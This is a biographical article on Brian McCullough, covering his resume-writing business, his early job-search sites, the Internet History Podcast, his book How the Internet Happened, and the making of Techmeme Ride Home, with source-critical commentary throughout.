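# Brian McCullough: web entrepreneur, internet historian and host of the Ride Home technology podcast

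## The job-search companies McCullough built on the early web

Brian McCullough is an American internet entrepreneur, author and podcaster. He hosts Tech Brew Ride Home, a daily programme that covers technology news in about fifteen minutes, and has run a venture capital fund that raised its money from the show's listeners. Long before the podcast, he founded a company that sold resumes (CVs) over the web, and it paid for most of what he tried next.

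He started that company in 1999, as a student. He then launched two job-search sites, WhereAreTheJobs.com in 2003 and WhoToTalkTo.com in 2005, and ran a blog, TheJobBored.com, from 2007 to 2011. By 2014 he was publishing the Internet History Podcast. TED gave him a residency in 2016, and his book *How the Internet Happened* came out in 2018. In March 2018 he launched Techmeme Ride Home, named after the technology news site Techmeme. The business-news publisher Morning Brew has released the show as Tech Brew Ride Home since August 2025.

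Nearly everything on record about the early companies comes from McCullough himself. His fullest account is an interview of more than two and a half hours, Metacast's *The Past and the Present of the Internet with Brian McCullough* (2023). He was recalling events up to 23 years old and admitted that parts were hazy. His shorter account on the podcast Business Books and Company gives the same order and years for the companies. Independent evidence exists for two of them, ResumeWriters.com and WhoToTalkTo.com.

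### The dot-com bubble

The dot-com bubble was the rise in internet companies' share prices in the late 1990s and their collapse from 2000. Accounts of it usually start with Netscape, whose browser gave many people their first look at the web and which went public in August 1995. More than seventeen million new websites were created before the century ended, according to Hidden Forces' *A History of the Internet*.

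McCullough told Business Books and Company that Netscape was unusual at the time because it went public within two years of its founding and without much profit. Investors bought shares anyway because they had watched Microsoft get rich by making computers usable for ordinary people. They expected similar profits for whoever did the same for the internet, which had everyone alive as a possible customer. Many companies then followed Netscape onto the stock market with no profit at all, and they needed continual new investment to keep going.

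The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and lost more than three quarters of its value over the next two and a half years. It took 15 years to pass that peak, though McCullough remembers it taking 13. New investment dried up, and companies that could not cover their costs from sales went bankrupt. For about three years afterwards, he says, basically everyone thought the internet had been a fad. The crash affected his first company differently because it was small and had paying customers and no venture capital.

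### ResumeWriters.com

McCullough grew up in Florida and went to the University of Florida, where he tried several subjects, including art history and computer science, before choosing an English degree with a concentration in film. He wanted to write screenplays, and he had to write one to graduate. In the summer of 1998 he chose a subject that filled the magazines, and his screenplay, *Palo Alto*, was about young people heading to Silicon Valley to get rich. He knew nothing about business, so he subscribed to *Business Week*, *Fortune* and *Wired* to learn about it.

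McCullough's screenplay went nowhere, but his reading gave him an idea for a business. He found a *Wired* article about someone at Harvard who ran a company editing college application essays. He could already write HTML, the code behind web pages, so he copied the idea. In 1999 he registered editmenow.com and put up flyers around campus offering to have people edit students' essays, though he did the editing himself. Orders came in only when essays were due. People needed resumes year-round, and not only students, so he added a resume service, which soon became his main business.

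This sequence probably explains why his biographies disagree about when he started. Internet History Podcast's *About the Author* describes him as "in the Internet game since 1998", and Hidden Forces repeats the phrase. Others, such as his author page at Audible, date the founding of ResumeWriters.com to 1999, when he was still in college. Both long interviews date the screenplay to 1998 and his first company to 1999, so 1999 is the better date for the start of his business career.

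McCullough's 1999 company was called EditMeNow. He bought the name ResumeWriters.com as the dot-com bubble was bursting, which he places between the end of 1999 and 2000. He paid $2,000, and the seller told him it would have been $200,000 six months earlier.

Early search engines relied heavily on domain names to rank results, so someone who searched for "resume writers" was likely to see resumewriters.com near the top. The company's other source of customers was AdWords, which Google opened in October 2000 to sell advertisements beside its search results. McCullough says he opened an account in its first week or month, spent about $100, and sold about $150 worth of resumes. He doubled the spending, then raised it again, and sales kept pace. Google at first charged for every thousand times an advertisement appeared and introduced payment by the click in 2002, so the eight cents a click he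 remembers paying for the word "resumes" probably dates from then or later. At that rate, $100 bought 1,250 visitors, and one or two orders would have covered the cost.

For the first year, McCullough wrote every resume himself, seven or eight a day. He had graduated by then and was also moving boxes off a conveyor belt at FedEx. He kept that job for about six months and quit the week the site first made $1,000. Later he hired contract writers. By late 2022, he told Metacast, the company was using between 60 and 90 of them around the world, depending on the season.

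A critical review by Find My Profession describes how the service worked by 2024. Customers chose one of seven packages, from about $170 for a student resume to about $390 for an academic or medical CV with extras, and filled in a worksheet about their career. The company matched them with a writer, who sent a first draft within 72 hours and revised it with them. Customers who got no interview within 60 days could have their resume rewritten free.

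Find My Profession also sells resumes, and its review gives ResumeWriters.com 45 points out of 100 and itself 100, so the verdict deserves little weight. An easier complaint to check is that ResumeWriters.com advertised more than 250,000 satisfied clients, yet the reviewers found only one customer review on Trustpilot and one at the Better Business Bureau. They also report that the company claimed most of its writers had been there since 1999, which cannot be right if McCullough wrote everything himself for the first year.

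The writers also worked for other resume companies, and McCullough has suggested judging any new competitor by whether his contractors were writing for it. If rivals could hire the same people, the company's advantages were its name, its advertising and its system for assigning orders.

McCullough also sought customers through the big job sites, which often sent their users to a preferred resume service. He flew to New York to pitch for that role at HotJobs, one of the largest. The night before, he saw an advertisement for his main competitor, Resume.com, inside a urinal at a bar and took it as a good omen. He wore a suit to the pitch and was the only person in the 200-person office wearing one. He doesn't say, when he tells the story, whether he got the deal.

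McCullough says Resume.com, a venture-backed company, went bankrupt in the dot-com bust while his own company carried on. But the World Privacy Forum's *2003 Job Search Privacy Study* lists Resume.com among the resume services with a working website in October 2003. The company may have failed later than he remembers, or a new owner may have kept the site going.

The same study is the best outside evidence that ResumeWriters.com was a real business in those years. Its researchers were concerned that a site called HotResumes.com had said it bought resumes from writing services, and had sold thousands of them without their owners' knowledge. On 22 October 2003 they e-mailed 20 resume services, without identifying themselves, to ask whether they ever shared or sold customers' resumes, and twelve answered. ResumeWriters.com replied, "Privacy is guaranteed. This e-mail will stand as proof." The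 researchers cited the company's written policy as an example of best practice, though they would have preferred it on its own page rather than in the terms of use. They also described a trade of small firms, of one to 35 people, that charged from about $50 to over $800 a resume.

McCullough says the recession kept the company alive, because people who lose their jobs need resumes. From 2001 to 2003, a good third of his customers were people the technology industry had laid off. He created a separate product for them, and Find My Profession found it still on the price list two decades later. He says the business does well in slumps (in 2008 it was making money "hand over fist") and in booms, when people look for better jobs, and is weakest in between.

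The worst threat came a few years after the bust, when the job site Monster.com went into resume writing and bought so many Google advertisements that the price of a click rose sharply. McCullough says his company almost failed. It survived that too, and over the years it bought two competitors, ResumeWriting.com and ResumeService.com. He still owned it in late 2022. He didn't give Metacast a revenue figure, but said the company would never be big and had "funded all of my crazy schemes for 22 years".

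### WhereAreTheJobs.com and WhoToTalkTo.com

The first of those schemes was WhereAreTheJobs.com, in 2003. McCullough had come across Friendster, an early social network, and thought the idea should work for finding jobs. His site let people trade job leads.

Others thought so too. Chicago Magazine's *Will Work for Friends* (2009) notes that LinkedIn, the professional network, launched the same year. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that venture capital firms were eager to back companies of this kind, although an earlier set of social networks had failed in the crash. Those sites had shown that people wanted an easier way to use their connections, including for job searches, but building a network on them took too much work.

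McCullough used the resume money to hire an engineer, who built the site in his spare time for $10,000. He says the engineer later worked on video streaming at Major League Baseball, then became one of the key people behind streaming at Netflix. McCullough tells the story to illustrate the bust, when people of that ability were out of work and could be found on Craigslist, the classified advertising site. Of WhereAreTheJobs.com's fate, he says only that it "obviously did not become LinkedIn". He does not say how many users it had or when it closed, and no independent record of the site has turned up.

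WhoToTalkTo.com, in 2005, was a second attempt at the same idea and is better documented. Search Engine Watch's *WhoToTalkTo.com*, a short trade report from the launch, describes a site where users had to post a job listing before they could search the others. Each new user therefore added to the database, and the company did not have to persuade employers to advertise. McCullough hoped to collect 100,000 listings a month this way. At launch the site covered only Michigan, which the report calls its home area. Nothing else connects McCullough with Michigan, but his own biography describes him as a co-founder, so the link may have been a partner's.

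The rule solved the lack of listings that every listings site faces on its first day. But it required visitors to do work before they had a reason to bother, and it gave people who knew of no vacancy a reason to make one up. Whether either problem hurt the site is guesswork. McCullough says that it reached a quarter of a million users and that he closed it because, "for various reasons", it was not working. He had no outside investors, so the decision was his. He says he sold the site's patents and other intellectual property for a little bit of cash, but he names neither the patents nor the buyer. The launch report confirms that the site existed and how people got in, but the number of users and the patent sale rest on his word.

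### The blog, the column and the years off

Describing the years from 2006 to 2012, McCullough told Metacast, "I kind of don't do anything because I don't need to." ResumeWriters.com ran in the background and covered his living costs. He invested small amounts in a few start-ups, went to technology meetups, and wrote.

His writing is the most poorly documented part of his career. According to his biography on the Internet History Podcast website, he ran the blog TheJobBored.com (a pun on "job board") from 2007 through 2011 and was "briefly" a career columnist for *The Baltimore Sun* during that time. The biography does not describe what he published on the blog or say why he stopped. No outside trace of the blog or example of the column has turned up. Dead blogs and short-lived newspaper columns often vanish, so this gives little reason to doubt him, but both facts rest on that one page.

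If the biography is right, he had by then spent more than a decade writing for other people, first to order for job seekers and later under his own name. He had also regularly bought advertising, so he knew what it cost to reach a thousand people, which proved useful once he had his own audience to sell to advertisers. He had seen the industry from the inside, though never from near the top, and told Business Books and Company, "I'm not a big important player or anything." He missed the first four years because he was still at school when Netscape went public, but he remembered the crash and the slow recovery firsthand. By about 2012, the founders he met at those meetups were ten years younger than he was and had started asking him what the dot-com era had been like.

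## The Internet History Podcast and the book How the Internet Happened

McCullough meant to answer those younger founders with a book. He started on it in 2012 and began interviewing people in the industry, including Jeff Bezos's first hire at Amazon. He told Business Books and Company that a 90-minute interview with that employee might produce two sentences in a book five years later. That seemed a waste, so he released the recordings as the Internet History Podcast.

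Soon after the podcast began in early 2014, a listener asked in the comments whether McCullough was writing a book. He replied that he was "unsure". A book had been the original idea, he said, but the podcast was turning out to be more fun.

McCullough named two audiences on the Internet History Podcast's website. One was a 14-year-old programmer who had not lived through the period. He wanted "to tell her the history and catch her up". The other was his father, who carried a computer in his pocket more powerful than anything involved in the moon landing and might like to know how it got there.

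### How he made the podcast

The podcast has two main kinds of episode. In the narrated ones, which McCullough called chapters, he reads a researched history of a company or product. In the others, he interviews someone who was there. The Irish Times' *Back to the future with the Internet History Podcast* also lists a miscellaneous category, which includes discussions of the story so far.

His first chapter, on the Mosaic web browser, is a good example of the method. Marc Andreessen and other young programmers built Mosaic at the NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. McCullough tells how it caught on almost overnight, how the centre's managers took it away from its creators, and how it served as a trial run for Netscape. He listed 16 sources with the episode, including four books, two videos and articles from *Fortune* and *The New York Times*. In comments on the podcast's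 site, he explained that he would write each chapter from existing sources, post it for feedback, and revise it after interviewing people.

One listener complained that McCullough had called Andreessen a lesser programmer four or five times and sounded jealous. The same listener doubted that Jim Clark had co-founded Netscape out of "revenge" for losing control of his previous company, Silicon Graphics. McCullough partly accepted the first complaint and said he had worried about sounding that way. But he maintained that Mosaic was a team effort, because Andreessen had worked on only one version and other people wrote the ones everybody remembers. He had heard this from the programmers themselves. His early guests included Jon Mittelhauser, who worked on the Windows versions and appeared in Internet History Podcast's *Chapter 1, Supplemental 4*, and Aleks Totic, who was responsible for the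 Mac version. McCullough defended his account of Clark's motive by citing Clark's own statements and a book by Michael Lewis, though he admitted that he had not managed to get an interview.

He treated Microsoft the same way. In one chapter he asked whether Bill Gates had really missed the internet, and in the next, Internet History Podcast's *Bill Gates "Gets" The Internet*, he told how younger employees pushed the company towards it. Then, in Internet History Podcast's *Chapter 2, Supplemental 1*, he interviewed Hadi Partovi, one of the original nine people on Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer.

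The interviews could cover one person's experience in much more depth than a book chapter could. McCullough thought TheGlobe.com, an early social site founded by two college students, was the quintessential dot-com company. He had already interviewed one founder, Todd Krizelman, who was short of time and less personal than McCullough had hoped. In December 2018 he had the other founder, Stephan Paternot, on the podcast for two and a half hours over three episodes. He had planned two, but while editing he made a third because Paternot had so much to say about rebuilding his life after the collapse. The series began two months after the book came out, too late to inform it.

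McCullough did the interviewing and editing himself, according to Two Thirds Done's *More Than You Will Ever Want to Know* (2015), a blog post by one of his guests. McCullough had never heard of this guest, who approached him and then talked on the podcast about Intel and the creation of the cable modem. So the archive depends partly on who volunteered and partly on whom McCullough knew to ask.

McCullough's *Internet History Podcast* originally ran from 2014 to 2021, with 206 episodes totalling roughly 200 hours. He published 47 of them in 2015, the busiest year, but only two after August 2019, one in 2020 and one in 2021. He says the podcast became very popular but gives no audience figure. He revived it on 28 October 2025 with an interview with Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, and the feed has since grown to 218 episodes. The podcast has also broadened its scope, with recent episodes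 on the AI company Hugging Face and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind.

The podcast also brought him wider attention. TED, the conference organisation, made him a resident in 2016, and he gave a short talk that summer. Agent Palmer, a blog by a listener who had heard every episode, lists the talk as *History in the digital age*. He announced the video that November in *My TED Talk is Live* (2016). TED's head, Chris Anderson, later supplied a quotation to promote the book, and TED's website published an extract.

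### From podcast to book

Liveright, part of W. W. Norton, published *How the Internet Happened: From Netscape to the iPhone* on 23 October 2018. McCullough had announced it for that spring. He says the podcast's success allowed him to sell the book, which he described as "loosely based" on the episodes.

San Diego State University's *How the Internet Happened* lists the book's 17 chapters. The first seven cover Mosaic and Netscape, Microsoft, America Online (AOL), big media companies' first web ventures, Yahoo and the early search engines, Amazon, and eBay. The next three cover the dot-com bubble. The rest run from Google and Napster through the iPod, PayPal, blogs, Wikipedia and YouTube to Facebook, early smartphones and the iPhone.

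Most of this follows the podcast's order, but in much less detail. The podcast has several narrated episodes on Mosaic and Netscape alone, plus the interviews, while the book has one chapter on them. McCullough says he goes "deeper in the weeds" in the podcast than he was allowed to go in print. He fought hard to keep the bubble chapters, which make up about a sixth of the main text, because he thinks Americans have lurched from one bubble to another ever since.

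### What McCullough argues

McCullough starts from the idea that the web hid the difficult parts of the internet from ordinary people, as windows and icons had done for the computer. He calls Netscape's stock market flotation the "big bang" of the era. Netscape's programmers also changed how companies made software. They released their own over the internet instead of in shrink-wrapped boxes, asked users what was wrong with it, and quickly put out a new version.

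McCullough likes to show how one company prepared the public for another. Two of his examples in Software Engineering Daily's *Internet History (and Future) with Brian McCullough* (2019) are that Spotify might not exist without the lessons of Napster, and that Airbnb might not exist without the trust between strangers that eBay established. In talks about the book, he also described how newspapers considered investing in eBay, whose listings threatened their classified advertising, but were put off because it had no inventory. They missed that eBay was a good business because its users did the work.

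He gave two of these talks in December 2018, an hour-long one at Google and another for the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. In the podcast episode, *How the Internet Happened* (McCullough and Dixon, 2018), he and Chris Dixon, a partner at the firm, discussed how people adopt new technology. The Waiter's Pad's *Brian McCullough* (2019) quotes from both talks. McCullough told Dixon that "sometimes just good enough technology is good enough". Gates had expected the digital future to arrive through television and broadband, and he overlooked the slow, ugly internet that people already had.

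McCullough explains the dot-com bubble mainly through incentives. His main example in the extract on TED's site, *A revealing look at the dot-com bubble of 2000* (2018), is Priceline, which let customers name their price for unsold airline seats. It launched in April 1998 and spent more than $20 million on advertising in six months. When it went public in March 1999, it ended its first day worth $9.8 billion, despite losses of $142.5 million. Venture capitalists did not need such a company to make a profit, because they made their money by selling their shares once it went public. The people left holding the shares were mostly ordinary investors. They put $260 billion into US share funds in 2000, as the market was falling, while dot-com insiders sold $43 billion of stock between September 1999 and July 2000.

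The argument about incentives is convincing, but the Priceline figures explain less than they seem to. McCullough says the company lost an average of $30 on every ticket. It sold about 100,000 tickets in its first seven months, so it lost about $3 million on them. Even after adding advertising and allowing for the slightly different periods the figures cover, most of the $142.5 million loss is unexplained.

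He also argues that the bubble left useful infrastructure behind, and compares it with the British railway mania of the 1840s. Investors lost heavily then too, but the lines Parliament authorised in those years came to make up 90 per cent of the country's rail network. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid 80.2 million miles of fibre-optic cable across the United States, far more than anyone needed at the time, and many of the companies went bankrupt. By 2004 the price of bandwidth had fallen by more than 90 per cent, and companies such as Facebook could later serve huge numbers of people at a cost that would have been impossible in 1998.

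McCullough usually credits timing when he explains why some companies lasted. He says Amazon survived because it borrowed heavily just before the crash. Google was growing when almost nobody else was hiring, so it had its pick of engineers. AOL depended on dial-up connections, which were bound to disappear, and it failed to see that its instant messenger was already a social network. Asked what was special about Facebook, he replied, "Absolutely nothing." It reached people at college, when they are at their most sociable, and Mark Zuckerberg then watched the data on what they did.

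Saying that an idea came too early can explain too much, because it fits any idea that failed in 1999 and worked in 2010. McCullough is more persuasive when he says what was missing, such as cheap bandwidth or enough customers (about 400 million people were online in 2000, and more than two billion ten years later). He also wavers on Google and Yahoo. He says that Google had science in its DNA while Yahoo thought of itself as a media company, but he also says that Yahoo might be today's Google if it had come second, which, if true, would mean that this difference did not matter very much.

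Microsoft crushed Netscape, and the US government sued Microsoft for abusing its monopoly. McCullough's boldest claim is that the case made Microsoft too cautious to buy Amazon, Google or Facebook when they were small, and that Netscape therefore "took that bullet for us". This is plausible for the years just after the lawsuit, but less so for Facebook, since Microsoft bought a small stake in it in 2007 and tried to buy all of Yahoo in 2008.

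He ends with the iPhone because he thinks it and Facebook depended on each other. People wanted a reason to carry a smartphone, and Facebook needed a device that people without technical skills could use. In conversation he has said that Facebook opened to the general public six months after the iPhone, but it opened in September 2006, nine months before the phone went on sale. The two events are still close enough together for his argument to work.

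### Reviews and criticisms

Most reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews' *How the Internet Happened* (2018), posted that July, noted that most parts of the story were already well documented but that few other histories connected them so fluently. The reviewer also warned that anyone puzzled by a term like "graphical user interface" might find it "tough slogging". *Library Journal* gave the book a starred review and, according to W. W. Norton's *How the Internet Happened* (2018), named it one of its best books of the year. Chris Fredrick, in BookBrowse's *Summary and Reviews of How the Internet Happened by Brian McCullough*, thought it had just the right amount of detail.

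Jon Gertner reviewed *How the Internet Happened* for *The Wall Street Journal* in November 2018. He praised McCullough for showing how the start-ups' histories interlocked and how their founders fought in the financial markets as well as over technology. But in the review's opening, which RealClearHistory's *Internet Born of Serendipity, Friendship and Failure* (2018) reproduces, he also remarked that the companies were "all of them American, in his telling".

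The harshest review is REDEF's *Not How the Internet Happened*. The reviewer admired the chapters on browsers and the bubble, but thought McCullough went soft on the companies that are still powerful, and called the Facebook chapter a "gleeful coronation". When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, users protested that it invaded their privacy. McCullough counters that they viewed 12 billion pages in August, before the feature, and 22 billion in October. He mentions the Winklevoss twins only in passing and leaves out their claim that Zuckerberg had taken their idea. The reviewer also complained that the book describes endless all-night coding sessions without explaining what the programmers are coding.

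The objection about the News Feed is strong, because the protests happened within the period McCullough covers and page views do not show that the protesters were wrong. His history stops around 2008, so he could not have covered Facebook's later scandals. The reviewer also points out that McCullough does discuss addiction when he writes about the BlackBerry, a phone that was effectively defunct by 2018.

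The charge that he simply believed what founders told him is harder to support. He drafted the podcast chapters from books and press reports before most of the interviews, and the book has about 30 pages of notes. Even the REDEF reviewer credits him with debunking two founding myths, including the one about eBay's founder creating the site to help his fiancée collect Pez dispensers. The interviews sometimes corrected the legend too. NJTechWeekly's *History of the Commercial Internet Brought into Focus by Brian McCullough* reports that he said at a talk in Princeton that every Netscape engineer he spoke to had lived at the office for the mundane reason that they were 24 and all their friends were there. Still, he talked far more to people who had built things than to people who had objected to them.

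McCullough has conceded the point about American companies, at least for the podcast. In June 2019 he told listeners that he wished he could cover more history from outside North America, and played them a British programme about The Internet Bookshop, which sold books online before Amazon did. A few months earlier, he had said that he had neglected the law as a subject.

Others object to the title. Barker, in *How the Internet Happened*, enjoyed the book but pointed out that the internet is decades older than Netscape and that the book is mainly a history of the web. One podcast listener wanted to hear from the internet's inventors, such as Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn. McCullough agrees about the facts. Agent Palmer's *How the Internet Happened by Brian McCullough* quotes him as saying that he is writing about the "Internet Era", from roughly 1992 to 2008, and not the internet itself. The University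 of Illinois Distributed Museum uses the book in that narrower way, citing it as a source on the Mosaic browser, which began at the university.

No direct reply from McCullough to the REDEF review has turned up. The closest is his remark to Business Books and Company in 2023 that he is neither a historian nor a journalist and respects the craft of both. He also recalled that when he started the book, people asked whether he would explain how technology had changed their lives, but by the time it came out they were asking how it had ruined them. That probably accounts for some of the book's tone. On ending with the iPhone, he said that any attempt to bring the story up to date would have been outdated by publication. When the book came out, he had been covering current technology in a daily podcast for seven months.

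## How Techmeme Ride Home began and how an episode was made

The daily podcast took its name and much of its method from Techmeme, a news aggregator that the software engineer Gabe Rivera launched in September 2005. Techmeme selects, ranks and links to other publishers' reports instead of writing its own.

Rivera started with algorithms alone and added human editors in 2008. The software scans the full text of news articles, alerts the editors to new stories and helps organise the front page, as Rivera (2025) described in *Explaining, at some length, Techmeme's 20 years of consistency*. Next to the main reports, Techmeme links to other outlets' coverage and notable social media posts, so readers can see what happened and what people in the industry think of it. Every reader gets the same page, which Rivera considers an advantage over customisable services because it makes the page the industry's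 "shared context".

When the podcast began, Techmeme had a small but powerful readership. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, named Mark Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among its readers, and listed three rival services that had failed to displace it. Bloggers and journalists competed to get their articles onto the page, according to Simon Owens (2019), who covers the media business. Techmeme's name would therefore help a new technology podcast find listeners.

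### Who proposed the podcast

McCullough and Rivera had been friendly for years and met for coffee or dinner whenever one was in the other's city. Around the time the book came out, companies and publishers in New York were asking McCullough to make technology podcasts for them. He told Metacast that he mentioned this to Rivera and asked whether Rivera had ever thought of doing a Techmeme podcast. Rivera said that of course he had, but he didn't have time, so McCullough suggested doing it himself.

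He was remembering this almost five years later, but it fits what he wrote at the time to Nick Quah, who wrote a newsletter about podcasting. *Enough with the “round-robin hot takes”* (Quah, 2018) quotes McCullough as saying that Rivera had been considering a podcast for a while and that the two of them worked out the format together. So the idea was probably not McCullough's alone, though he was the one who offered to make the show. Rivera's account of the conversation is not on record.

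Rivera announced the podcast on 6 March 2018, in a post titled *You should immediately subscribe to Techmeme's new daily podcast*. He called it Techmeme's first and pointed readers to the previous day's episode as a sample. New episodes would come out at around 5pm Eastern time, Monday to Friday, and last 15 to 20 minutes. McCullough would run quickly through the top stories, name the publications they came from and cover the commentary, including by reading selected tweets aloud. Rivera introduced McCullough as an experienced interviewer of web pioneers and said he had been a fan of McCullough's Internet History Podcast for years.

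Most of this came from the website. Techmeme's ranking showed McCullough which stories were big. Because a listener in a car can't click links, the podcast named the publications and put the links in the show notes, the text that accompanies each episode. The tweets replaced the posts that Techmeme places beside the news. Everyone heard the same episode, as everyone sees the same page, though that is true of almost any podcast.

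Techmeme reorders its page all day, but a podcast episode doesn't change after release. Listeners also can't skim an episode the way readers can skim the page. McCullough estimates that a reader can catch up on Techmeme in 30 seconds, while his show takes 15 minutes, so he had to offer something more to justify the extra time.

McCullough wanted the podcast to provide context as well as news. He told Quah that Techmeme was good for finding out what was new and what it meant, because it showed who had reported a story, who disputed it and who had tweeted "the real story". He did not want to copy the existing technology news shows, whose formula was to "get 3-4 people at a table and get round-robin hot takes".

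Peter Kafka covered the launch for the technology site Recode. In the extract in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2018), he describes the podcast as "a slightly NPR-ified version of Techmeme" (NPR is the American public radio network), a straight summary of the day's main stories with a little more detail than the site's headlines and tweets.

When McCullough asked Quah whether anyone had done news aggregation "in a major way" in podcasts before, Quah was inclined to say yes. Panel programmes such as *Daily Tech News Show* and *This Week in Tech* also gather and discuss other people's reporting. But he accepted that McCullough wanted something faster, and compared it with the short news briefings that people were starting to get from Amazon's Alexa speakers. Quah seems to have been right, and the show was new mostly in having one person read a tight script that named its sources.

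McCullough based the title on day-parting, the practice broadcasters have followed since the 1920s of scheduling programmes to suit what people want at different hours. He thought podcasters had forgotten this because they were so pleased that listeners could choose their own time. He credited *The Daily*, the *New York Times* podcast, with showing that people would make a habit of a morning news programme, and he wanted them to form the same habit on the journey home. Still, he called the name "just a suggested use case" and was happy for people to save up a week of episodes for the weekend.

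### From the first tweet to the upload

McCullough described his routine to Metacast in November 2022, when the show was in its fifth year. He collected material all day, saving stories and tweets in Twitter lists and Slack, and always had more than he could use. During the interview he checked Techmeme and found that Elon Musk had restored Donald Trump's Twitter account. He said he would have to cover that the next morning and would save any tweet he saw with a good observation about it.

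At 8:30 the next morning he would read everything, choose the five to seven biggest stories and write a script. For each story he looked for reports worth quoting, perhaps one from *The Verge* and another from *Wired*, and for reactions from people in Silicon Valley. He thought a robot could do just the headlines. He gave the example of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed that month. He would report the collapse, then quote a publication's view of it and a particular person's comment.

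McCullough was "in trouble" if he had not recorded by 11:30. Recording took about 20 minutes and editing another hour and a half, and he usually published by noon or one o'clock. To publish at noon, he had to finish the reading and the script in about an hour and forty minutes. An episode covered five to seven stories in 15 minutes, so each story got two or three minutes, minus time for advertisements.

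The midday finish dates from the pandemic, so the show no longer came out at the hour its title suggests. AdvertiseCast's *Techmeme Ride Home*, a page for potential advertisers, still advertised the news "every day at 5pm" in 2024. McCullough admitted that he sometimes missed a big afternoon story and had to cover it the next day. This was a loss for a technology programme, because many American companies publish their results after the stock market closes at 4pm. He thought listeners had got used to it.

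McCullough read the script from his phone, with his head inside a small folding box lined with sound-absorbing foam. About three weeks into the show, he realised that plain reading sounded dull and that he had to perform the words like an actor. This embarrassed him at first, and he didn't want anyone to hear him recording. He learned to write for his own speaking voice, even spelling phrases so that he would say them casually. He considers this the key to the show's success.

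He edited in GarageBand, Apple's basic audio program, because he knew it very well. When he stumbled over a sentence, he paused, said it again and later cut the bad attempt. He made the cut right at the end of the last good word, where listeners don't notice it, a technique he had learned from interviewing the developer of the MP3 format for the Internet History Podcast. He had paid editors at various times, but he could do the job faster himself because he remembered where he had made mistakes.

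McCullough chose the stories, wrote the script, read it and edited the recording himself. He did not have to find the news, because Techmeme had already sorted it and much of the commentary. But an episode could go out without anyone else hearing it, and its accuracy depended on the publications he quoted and how well he had read them that morning.

### Fridays and weekends

On Fridays McCullough added a weekend reading list of longer articles, such as magazine features and investigations. He couldn't cover these in two or three minutes, so he recommended them instead of summarizing them.

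A year after the podcast's launch, McCullough began releasing weekend interviews in the same feed. Product Hunt's *Techmeme Ride Home Weekend Episodes* (2019) gives their launch date as 5 March 2019 and advertises "deeper dives" with people in the news. Rivera had originally distinguished the podcast from shows that focused on interviews, so the weekend episodes widened its format. They also brought McCullough back to the interviewing he had done on the Internet History Podcast.

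Peter Kafka, who had written about the launch, was a guest on Techmeme Ride Home in December 2020. In the notes to the episode, *(Bonus) Peter Kafka on Media, Hollywood, Substack and TikTok* (2020), McCullough introduced him as someone the show should have invited long before.

McCullough prepared differently for these bonus episodes. For a subject he did not know well, such as FTX, he would write about 30 questions and expect to ask ten. The spare questions let him follow the conversation wherever it went. In his view, a bad interviewer decides beforehand where the conversation should end up and keeps dragging the guest back to that point.

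### Complaints about opinion

McCullough had rejected the panel shows' hot takes, but his own programme contained plenty of opinion. In its first fortnight, Quah called it a "snippy roundup". Andrew Wilkinson, a regular listener who later invested in McCullough's podcast company, praised the show's "acerbic hot takes" in Never Enough's *The Daily Podcast Revolution* in December 2019.

Other listeners liked them less, and two of the four reviews shown on the Apple Podcasts page for Ride Home Media's *Techmeme Ride Home* complain of bias. In July 2024 one reviewer recommended the show "for daily recaps only". The reviewer thought that anything beyond the headlines took McCullough outside his Silicon Valley bubble and that he wanted Twitter to fail, and later accused him of promoting Kamala Harris in that year's presidential election. Another loved the weekday news but stopped following the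 show after a bonus interview about energy, objecting that McCullough had fed the guest questions instead of making the guest defend the argument.

The other two reviewers were happy. One praised the show for "just the right amount of personal opinion" and paid for a subscription despite having no interest in the bonus episodes. Four reviews are too few to show what most listeners thought, but three of the four reviewers preferred the daily news to the rest.

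The complaint about the interview is more convincing because it matches how McCullough says he works. He told Metacast that when famous founders gave him a flattering version of events for the Internet History Podcast, he let them talk while thinking, "That's not how it happened." He considered their version worth having even when he didn't believe it. That approach is reasonable for oral history, where other witnesses can fill in the rest, but it works less well when a guest appears alone to argue about a current issue. Some later guests also ran companies that his venture capital fund had invested in, which gave him a reason not to press them.

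The charge of bias in the daily news is harder to judge without reading the scripts. But the format gives McCullough's choices more weight than they would have on Techmeme, because a listener hears only the two or three posts he picked, while a reader of the website can look through a whole cluster of contrasting ones.

He does not appear to have answered these reviews. The closest he comes to a defence is his general view that headlines without context are not worth a podcast, which is a reason to include reactions but not a way to choose whose.

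### Whose show it was

Listeners could easily have thought that Techmeme made the programme. In his launch post, Rivera used "we" throughout, called the show "our flavor of tech news aggregation" and invited potential advertisers to get in touch. The Apple Podcasts description opened with a promise of daily news, followed by "From Techmeme.com". Even Owens, who had interviewed McCullough, introduced him in *Why Hulu is poised to become an advertising juggernaut* as the founder of "Techmeme's daily podcast".

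McCullough describes a much looser relationship. He told Metacast that his contract with Rivera let him use the Techmeme name in return for a percentage of the advertising revenue. He insisted on full editorial control and called himself "completely independent". The two accounts are compatible, since a licence is worth more if the public associates the product with the brand. But neither man has published the contract, and McCullough did not give the percentage or say how long the licence ran.

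The credits on the feed partly support him. Apple Podcasts lists Ride Home Media, the company McCullough set up with James Welsh to make more daily podcasts, as both creator and copyright holder. However, Wilkinson described Ride Home Media as new in December 2019, so it probably did not own the show at the start. Podnews' *Tech Brew Ride Home*, which takes its data from the feed since the 2025 name change, lists a different copyright holder, Amalgamated Internets, LLC. There is no record of who owns that company or whether the rights ever passed between the two companies. Publishers write these copyright lines themselves, so the lines don't prove ownership, but neither one credits Techmeme.

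McCullough's move of the show to Morning Brew in 2025 is better evidence that he owned it and licensed the Techmeme name. MacVoices' *Podcast Essential Listening* (2025) found the same format and content under the new name, as one would expect if the licence had ended. If Techmeme had owned the programme, McCullough would have needed to acquire it first, and there is no sign that he did.

It is less clear who sold the advertising in the first year. Rivera's invitation suggests that some enquiries went through Techmeme, at least at the launch. According to Wilkinson, Ride Home Media was handling sales for its shows by the end of 2019. In 2022 McCullough said that an advertising network sold some of the slots and that other advertisers came to him directly. AdvertiseCast, an advertising network, listed the show as "Exclusive" in 2024. The podcast also asked listeners for money to support "Brian's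 work".

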